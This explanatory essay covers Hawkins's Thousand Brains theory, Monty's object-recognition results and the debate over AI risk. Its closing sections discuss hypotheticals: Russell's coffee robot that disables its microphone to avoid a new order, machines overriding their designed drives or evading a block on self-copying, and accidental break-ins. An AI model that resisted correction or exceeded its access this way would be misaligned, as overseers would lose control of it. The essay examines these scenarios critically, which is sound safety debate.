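The theory is also hard to tie to specific anatomy. In Numenta's forum thread, *Jeff's new article in IEEE Spectrum*, layer 6a represents location. In the December 2017 talk, 6a represents the orientation of the finger and 6b its location, while in the 2025 paper 6a represents location and 6b orientation. Hawkins and colleagues say that failing to find grid cells in the neocortex would not disprove their main conjectures, since columns might track location in another way. That is logically fair, but it leaves experimenters fewer ways to show that the theory is wrong.

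### Thousands of models of the same cup

When the essay appeared, Peter Hankins, who wrote the blog Conscious Entities, found the claim implausible on its face. He pointed out that building the same model a hundred or a million times would use a lot of energy, and that the models might contradict each other.

Voting answers part of the second objection. When a reader on Numenta's forum asked how the brain settles conflicts between models, the company compared the process to recognising a song. The first note fits many songs, but two to four notes are usually enough to identify one. Columns likewise start with several candidate objects, then eliminate the wrong ones using new sensations, movements and each other's candidates. This works when columns are uncertain about which object is present. If two columns have learned different shapes for the same cup, voting may get them to agree that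 it is the cup without correcting either model.

The reply does not address energy. Duplicate models might justify the energy they use, because they let a hand recognise in one grasp an object that a single finger would have to explore. Whether they do depends on how much energy each model uses, which engineers can now measure in software.

### Monty

The Thousand Brains Project's software, Monty, is named after Vernon Mountcastle, the neuroscientist who proposed that the neocortex repeats one basic column. Monty's counterpart to a column is a learning module, which receives data from a small sensor patch and builds three-dimensional models of whole objects. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reported the first quantitative tests of Monty.

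Monty does what the 2017 simulations left out and works out where on the object its sensor is. It keeps many hypotheses at once, each consisting of an object, a rotation R, a location x on the object and a score. When the sensor moves by a distance and direction v, Monty updates the location:

x(new) = x(old) + R⁻¹v

Multiplying by R⁻¹ converts the movement into the object's reference frame. Monty then compares what the sensor detects with the stored model at the new location and adjusts the score. Monty relies mainly on shape, because a mismatch in the surface's orientation can lower the score but a mismatch in colour can't.

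The researchers trained Monty on 77 YCB objects in a simulator, showing it each object in 14 rotations and telling it the object's identity and rotation. The sensor saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, with depth. Monty then had to identify objects and their rotations under increasingly difficult conditions:

| Test condition | Objects identified | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
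| Sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last result is impressive because many household objects are hard to tell apart without their colours. It also supports Hawkins's argument for CAD-like models, since none of these rotations or colours appeared in Monty's training.

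Planned movement helped only slightly. Monty can compare its two best hypotheses, find where they differ most and look there. For example, if an object could be a spoon or a fork, Monty can look at its head. Adding this ability to a simpler rule for following an object's surface raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 percent and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. Voting increased speed more. With more modules holding duplicate models, Monty needed far fewer steps, while accuracy stayed about the same.

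The researchers compared Monty with vision transformers, deep networks that process images. To make the test fairer, they kept Monty's sensor in one place, where it could tilt but not move around the object. After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50 percent, compared with about 30 percent for a transformer trained from scratch. After eight views, Monty reached 88 percent, though its average rotation error was still 46 degrees. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images was as good as Monty at identifying objects but much worse at judging their rotation.

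The researchers also taught both systems the 77 objects one at a time. Monty's accuracy declined slightly as similar objects accumulated, while the pretrained transformer showed catastrophic forgetting. Monty's task was easier than the comparison suggests, because it creates a new reference frame for each new object and the researchers identify each object for it during training, so it has little opportunity to overwrite earlier learning. Leadholm and colleagues reply that Monty ends up with only about 4 million parameters, compared with the transformer's 86 million, and that related models of fixed size also resist forgetting. To limit the transformer's forgetting, they stopped training it on each new object once it reached 90 percent accuracy, but they did not use the usual remedy of retraining it on earlier objects.

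Monty needed about 34,000 times less computation to train than the transformer trained from scratch, and 528 million times less than the pretrained one. The smaller figure is the fairer comparison, because the larger one counts all the pretraining computation toward this one task, although the same pretrained network can be used for many others. Even the smaller difference is enormous, and it is a partial answer to Hankins because it shows that learning a model of a cup can take very little computation. Recognition is less efficient, because the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows.

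Monty is still far from learning how an object like the essay's stapler moves. In these tests, it examined single, rigid objects in a simulator and never changed anything it touched. The Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors*, which also uses a stapler as its example, proposes a way to learn how objects change. Each module would have a second reference frame that stores changes, such as a moving hinge, so that the module could recognise the same movement on a different object. When the team wrote the proposal, it had implemented only the models of static objects, so Monty could learn the shape of a closed stapler but not what happens when someone presses it.

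The Thousand Brains Project has also tried Monty outside the simulator. The project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) describes a robot hackathon and work on ultrasound, and its *2026 and Beyond* (2025) includes new capabilities among the goals for 2026. Hawkins expects much more, predicting in a 2024 Fast Company article that AI built on the brain's sensorimotor principles will replace deep learning as the field's central technology. Leadholm and colleagues say only that their approach is promising and that Monty is at an early stage.

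### Deep networks that move

The transformers in these tests were image classifiers, which cannot move. As of 2026, many deep networks can move, and comparing Hawkins's kind of system with them would better test whether it has an advantage.

An agent that operates a computer is close to the program Hawkins imagined in 2017. It receives an image of the screen, chooses a click or keystroke, and sees what changes. If developers train it by trial and error, rewarding actions that complete a task, it learns from the results of its own movements, which meets the essay's definition. After training, the agent can still explore an unfamiliar website and use what it finds, but its weights usually stay fixed, so this is not the lasting learning Hawkins asked for.

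Robot models are a less clear case. Leadholm and colleagues describe the usual approach as training a large network on text and images from the internet, then adapting it to control a robot. In much of the second stage, the network imitates recorded movements, often made by a person steering the robot. Children learn in roughly the opposite order, handling objects first and talking about them later. A 1963 experiment by Held and Hein also suggests that making their own movements matters to animals, since kittens that did not control their own movement did not develop normal vision. Training robots by trial and error is one way to find out whether the same is true of networks.

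World models come closest to Helmholtz's idea. A world model is a network that learns to predict what an agent will sense next from what it senses now and what it does. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Hafner and colleagues trained an agent that learns such a model from its own experience and uses it to rehearse actions before taking them. This is sensorimotor learning, but it does not use Hawkins's mechanism, because the model has no built-in reference frame for each object and no columns that vote.

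So deep learning systems can learn through movement. Hawkins can still argue that they do so inefficiently, and Monty's figures give him some support. But nobody has shown that Monty would keep its advantage over a deep network that can also move, or on a task harder than recognising one object at a time.

### Is movement necessary?

The models that proved theorems in 2026 had no bodies to move, and they learned mostly by predicting words that people had written. If movement were necessary for intelligence, they should not have been able to prove theorems.

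Hawkins could reply that these models did move, since developers also train them by trial and error, and they can run programs and read the output. If following a link counts as movement, running a program surely does too. But then deep learning already has the property that the essay said it lacked. He could instead insist on three-dimensional models of objects, learned through the senses, but the theorem-proving models are counterexamples to that stricter requirement. In either case, the essay's third property no longer separates deep networks from intelligent machines.

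Hawkins might add that the people who wrote the models' training text had bodies, so the models learned from what those people had found out by moving. This is true, and it may explain why a network can learn so much about cups and staplers from text. But it doesn't show that every learner has to move, only that someone did, since people also learn most of their history and astronomy from other people's reports.

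The mathematical results are weaker evidence against Hawkins's idea about abstract thought. In the 2017 talk he suggested that the brain handles mathematics with the same machinery it uses for physical objects such as cups, treating a mathematical operation as a movement through an abstract space. A network trained on text might have learned something similar, but its success at proving theorems doesn't show whether it has, so researchers would have to look inside the network to find out.

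The case for learning through movement is strongest for physical skills. A robot can learn from a written description that a stapler has a hinge and a spring, but it has to press a particular stapler to learn how much force that one needs, because it may be stiff or jammed.

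## How the essay was received and what A Thousand Brains kept

Numenta promoted the essay on its forum and podcast, and the warmest responses came from people who already followed the company. In the forum thread *Jeff's new article in IEEE Spectrum*, one member called the article "fantastic and inspiring" and wondered why so few rivals were trying to copy the brain this closely. The thread links to a discussion on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. Few experts seem to have responded to the essay in print.

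Peter Hankins reviewed the whole special report on his blog, Conscious Entities, and was sympathetic to Hawkins's essay. He found the idea of duplicate models implausible, but he noted that Hawkins had a detailed theory and thought a reader would have to be bold to dismiss it. He also had more general doubts about copying the brain, since engineers who imitate it without understanding it may reproduce features that evolution left there by chance. He asked whether a machine would need two hemispheres, and observed that people fly even though nobody has replicated a feather. He still concluded that copying the brain was "probably an increasingly productive strategy".

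Hole and Ahmad (2021) cite the essay and Hawkins's two books in their review article *A thousand brains* to support the claim that today's techniques cannot lead to general AI, which would match people across a broad range of tasks. Subutai Ahmad was a vice-president of Numenta, so this is not an independent endorsement. They argue that, after six decades of limited progress, most routes in AI probably lead nowhere, so researchers should stay close to biology, which provides the only known example of intelligence.

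That argument is more modest than the essay's, because it requires only that the brain is a good place to look. But it depends on the other routes failing. In 2021 Hole and Ahmad wrote that AI had no capacity for abstract reasoning, but the mathematical results of 2026 have since undercut that claim. The two also acknowledged that no application of Numenta's model had shown superhuman ability, while deep learning had AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go better than any person.

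Prominent deep-learning researchers had commented on Hawkins's approach three years before the essay, in The Register's *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014). Geoffrey Hinton credited him with "great insights" into the brain's computations but called his algorithms "disappointing" so far. He preferred to start with methods that work, make them more like the brain, and see when that helps. Numenta later did something similar when it added sparsity and dendrites to ordinary deep networks.

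### A list that kept changing

Hawkins says in the essay that future machines may ignore much of biology but not the three properties he describes. He had given other lists before, with three principles in a 2012 talk, according to Strange Loop 2012 Notes, and six in the 2014 interview. CEO Interviews' *Jeff Hawkins* (2016), a transcript of a talk at Berkeley, has a longer list of "functional components". His 2021 book has yet another list, which *Attributes of general intelligence* and the blogger Pedersen summarise in slightly different terms. The table marks what he listed as a separate principle each time.

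| Principle | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of regions | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Sequence memory | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Sparse representations | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Continuous learning | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Sensing combined with movement | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Attention | | ✓ | | | |
| Emotions and motivations | | | ✓ | | |
| A counterpart to the hippocampus | | | ✓ | | |
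| Many models that vote | | | | | ✓ |
| Reference frames | | | | | ✓ |

An item dropped from Hawkins's list could remain part of his theory. Numenta reused sequence memory, for example, the network that distinguished the sequence ABCD from XBCY, in its model of touch. In 2014 Peter Norvig, Google's research director, told The Register that Hawkins was right to care about how things unfold over time, and predicted that deep learning would come to address this too. His prediction was correct. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, just as Hawkins was leaving sequence memory off his list. Those models learn mainly by predicting what comes next in a sequence.

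More surprisingly, the book omits sparse representations from its list of what AI needs. Four years earlier, Hawkins had held in the essay that nobody could build an intelligent machine without them. Numenta had not abandoned them, since Hole and Ahmad included them among six required properties in the year the book came out. Most likely, Hawkins had begun to describe what an intelligent system does and leave open how its cells do it. Similarly, he named rewiring as a mechanism in the essay, but in the book he asked for its result, continuous learning.

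This is an improvement, because engineers can protect old memories without growing synapses, and Monty represents locations with ordinary coordinates. But it also amounts to conceding that two of the essay's three requirements described how brains happen to work.

Revising a list is normal in research, but it fits less well with Hawkins's confidence at the time. In December 2014, he expected to finish the job in less than five years, according to *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014).

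### From every region to every column

Both of the book's additions grew out of the essay's third property. In June 2017 Hawkins claimed that every region of the neocortex learns three-dimensional models of objects. By the end of the year he claimed the same of individual columns, which is a much stronger claim because the neocortex has dozens of regions but roughly 150,000 columns, a figure *mental models* quotes from the book.

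The 2017 simulations supplied each column with its sensor's location on the object. In 2019, Hawkins, Marcus Lewis and other Numenta researchers proposed in *A framework for intelligence and cortical function based on grid cells in the neocortex* that every column computes this location itself, using cells similar to grid cells.

The paper also introduced displacement cells, which Hole and Ahmad explain with a coffee cup made up of a cylinder and a handle. A column that has already learned both parts could store the cup as those parts plus the displacement between their reference frames, so it would not have to learn every point on the handle again. Displacements could also represent an object's behaviour. When a stapler opens, the displacement between its top and its base changes, and a column could learn the order of those changes.

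Grid cells are well established in the entorhinal cortex, but Numenta first proposed displacement cells because its theory needed them. Numenta had simulations in which single columns learned hundreds of objects. It had much less evidence for the theory's boldest extension, that columns use the same reference frames for language and mathematics. Hole and Ahmad left abstract reasoning to a future version of the model.

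The move to columns also explains why hierarchy became less important. In the usual account, each level of the visual system detects more complex features than the one below, and only the top levels recognise an object. If columns at every level can recognise whole objects, recognition depends less on the hierarchy. Hole and Ahmad still use hierarchy to explain how the brain recognises objects too large for neighbouring columns to cover and how it combines senses such as sight and touch.

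*A Thousand Brains* is named for these many models. Hawkins thinks each thing a person knows is modeled in many columns, but not in all 150,000. In an interview with Sima, *‘AI will not destroy humanity’*, he put the number at hundreds to thousands of models for each thing and called this "an inevitable conclusion". That is too strong, since one shared model could also produce the expectations he describes.

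### What the essay left out

The essay ends with Hawkins's hopes for intelligent machines. He thinks humanity's survival may depend on them. He says they could build structures and extract resources on planets where people cannot yet live, and help with disease, climate and energy on Earth. He does not ask whether such machines could be dangerous, or what would motivate them to do this work.

Hawkins had already thought about both questions. *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* reports that he told an audience in 2014 that AI was not inherently dangerous but self-replication was. In the 2016 talk at Berkeley, he said that an intelligent machine would need emotions and motivations, which could be simple or complex. He also said he hoped for a "super mathematician" that worked day and night and robot engineers that could prepare Mars for settlers, but doubted he would live to see either.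 Deep networks have already made considerable progress toward such a mathematician.

Someone in the audience asked why the robots on Mars would still need people. According to CEO Interviews, Hawkins answered that designers would choose the machines' motivations and would not let them replicate, and he mentioned an opinion piece he had written on the subject for the news site Recode. So he held this view before he wrote the essay but did not include it.

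### A map has no motives

Hawkins, in *A Thousand Brains*, devotes a chapter to the existential risks of machine intelligence. His argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and such a model is like a map.
2. A map can show how to reach a place, but it "will not desire to go someplace".
3. In people, the older parts of the brain supply the desires. In a machine, designers would have to add them on purpose.
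4. Designers can also add safeguards, just as carmakers fit brakes that engage when the driver is about to hit something.
5. A machine with a harmful goal would threaten humanity only if it ignored later instructions and also controlled enough of the world's resources to prevent people from stopping it. Hawkins considers both improbable.

He concludes that intelligent machines pose no existential threat of their own. People could still misuse them, and he told Sima that misinformation and warfare were dangers. He accepts that a machine in charge of nuclear weapons could blackmail humanity, but says no single machine should have such power, for the same reason that no single person should.

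The division between neocortex and old brain matters more in *A Thousand Brains* than in the essay. Hawkins had used it to tell engineers what they could leave out, and in the book it became his main reason for thinking that the machine would be safe. Yet in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins*, a 2021 interview, he said that Numenta studied only the neocortex and that other parts of the brain were heavily involved in emotion and social behaviour. His argument for safety therefore depends on the part of the brain that his research covers least.

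### Who judges the plans?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who defends much of Hawkins's account of the brain, agrees that a learned model has no goals of its own. But he thinks AI modelled on the neocortex could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. His argument starts from a premise Hawkins accepts, that a useful machine needs goals. Hawkins writes that nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying around in the sun.

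So part of the machine must judge the plans that the learned model produces. Hawkins gives the example of a hungry person whose neocortex calmly reports two routes to food, one across a field where tigers live. The old brain associates tigers with danger and vetoes that route.

Byrnes asks what code would do the old brain's job in a machine. If that code were intelligent enough to understand the world, it would need motives of its own, so he assumes it is a fairly simple program. But a robot building a colony needs an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant. A simple program has no concept of a lubricant, so it would have to learn to rate the robot's thoughts about lubricant highly because they lead to something it already rates highly.

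This can go wrong in two ways. First, the program's rule may be a poor substitute for what people want. For example, a company might tell its machine to raise the share price, and the machine might hack the stock exchange. Second, the approvals that the judge learns may drift from the rule it started with. Byrnes finds an example of such a conflict in *A Thousand Brains*, where Hawkins encourages people to use the neocortex to thwart the old brain. A machine might override the drives its designers gave it, just as people can override the drives they got from evolution.

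A reader of Byrnes's review suggested that the judge could be a neural network trained to recognise good and bad plans, which would need no motives of its own. Byrnes was open to this, but someone would still have to choose the training examples, and he did not know which ones would be good enough.

He answers the fifth step of Hawkins's argument with a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. It predicts that hearing the new order will make it stop fetching coffee, which is a bad outcome by its present goal, so it switches off its microphone. Hawkins thinks a machine would ignore later requests only if someone designed it to, but nobody designed this robot to disobey.

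The comparison with car brakes has a similar weakness. Unlike a car with brakes, an intelligent machine that wanted to copy itself would look for ways around a block on copying.

The coffee robot is absurdly single-minded, and Byrnes agrees that designers should give a machine a broader goal, such as doing what its owner wants. But he argues that nobody knows how to install such a goal reliably. He shows that the third and fourth steps of Hawkins's argument assume a solution to this unsolved problem, though he does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

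Hawkins's argument would be stronger if engineers built only the map and gave it no motives. Byrnes once favoured this idea but came to doubt that such a system could think very well. Solving a hard problem means choosing which lines of thought to pursue, and he believes this requires something like reward. If he is right, intelligence and motivation are harder to separate than Hawkins supposes.

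### The Harris debate and harm by accident

Hawkins also defended his view in a 2021 debate with Sam Harris, the writer and podcast host. In *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, the blogger datadoodle objected that people reason from the same principles to opposite conclusions, so no one can be sure that a logical machine would not reason its way to something terrible. This is a fair reply to Hawkins's 2016 remark that the world would be more logical without human emotions, but a weaker reply to *A Thousand Brains*, because his main point there is that logic alone does not give a machine goals.

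A machine with a goal could also cause harm by accident. Suppose a company uses a machine to break into a simulated network as a security test, but a configuration error connects it to the internet. If the machine disregards signs that it is on a real network, it may break into another organisation's computers.

In this example nobody gave the machine a motive to attack a real organisation, so designers would have to do more than avoid adding harmful motives. Hawkins relies on people to withhold dangerous access, but here the machine would gain it through their mistake. But one break-in would be very far from controlling the world's resources, which he thinks a machine would have to do before it could prevent people from stopping it.

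In today's language models, training shapes knowledge and goals in the same set of weights. Hawkins instead wants designers to specify a machine's motives separately from its learned model, which might make the motives easier to inspect and correct. But those motives could still be wrong, and a machine with a harmless goal could still misjudge its situation. Engineers cannot yet test how such a machine would behave with real power, because Monty's main accomplishment so far is recognising household objects.
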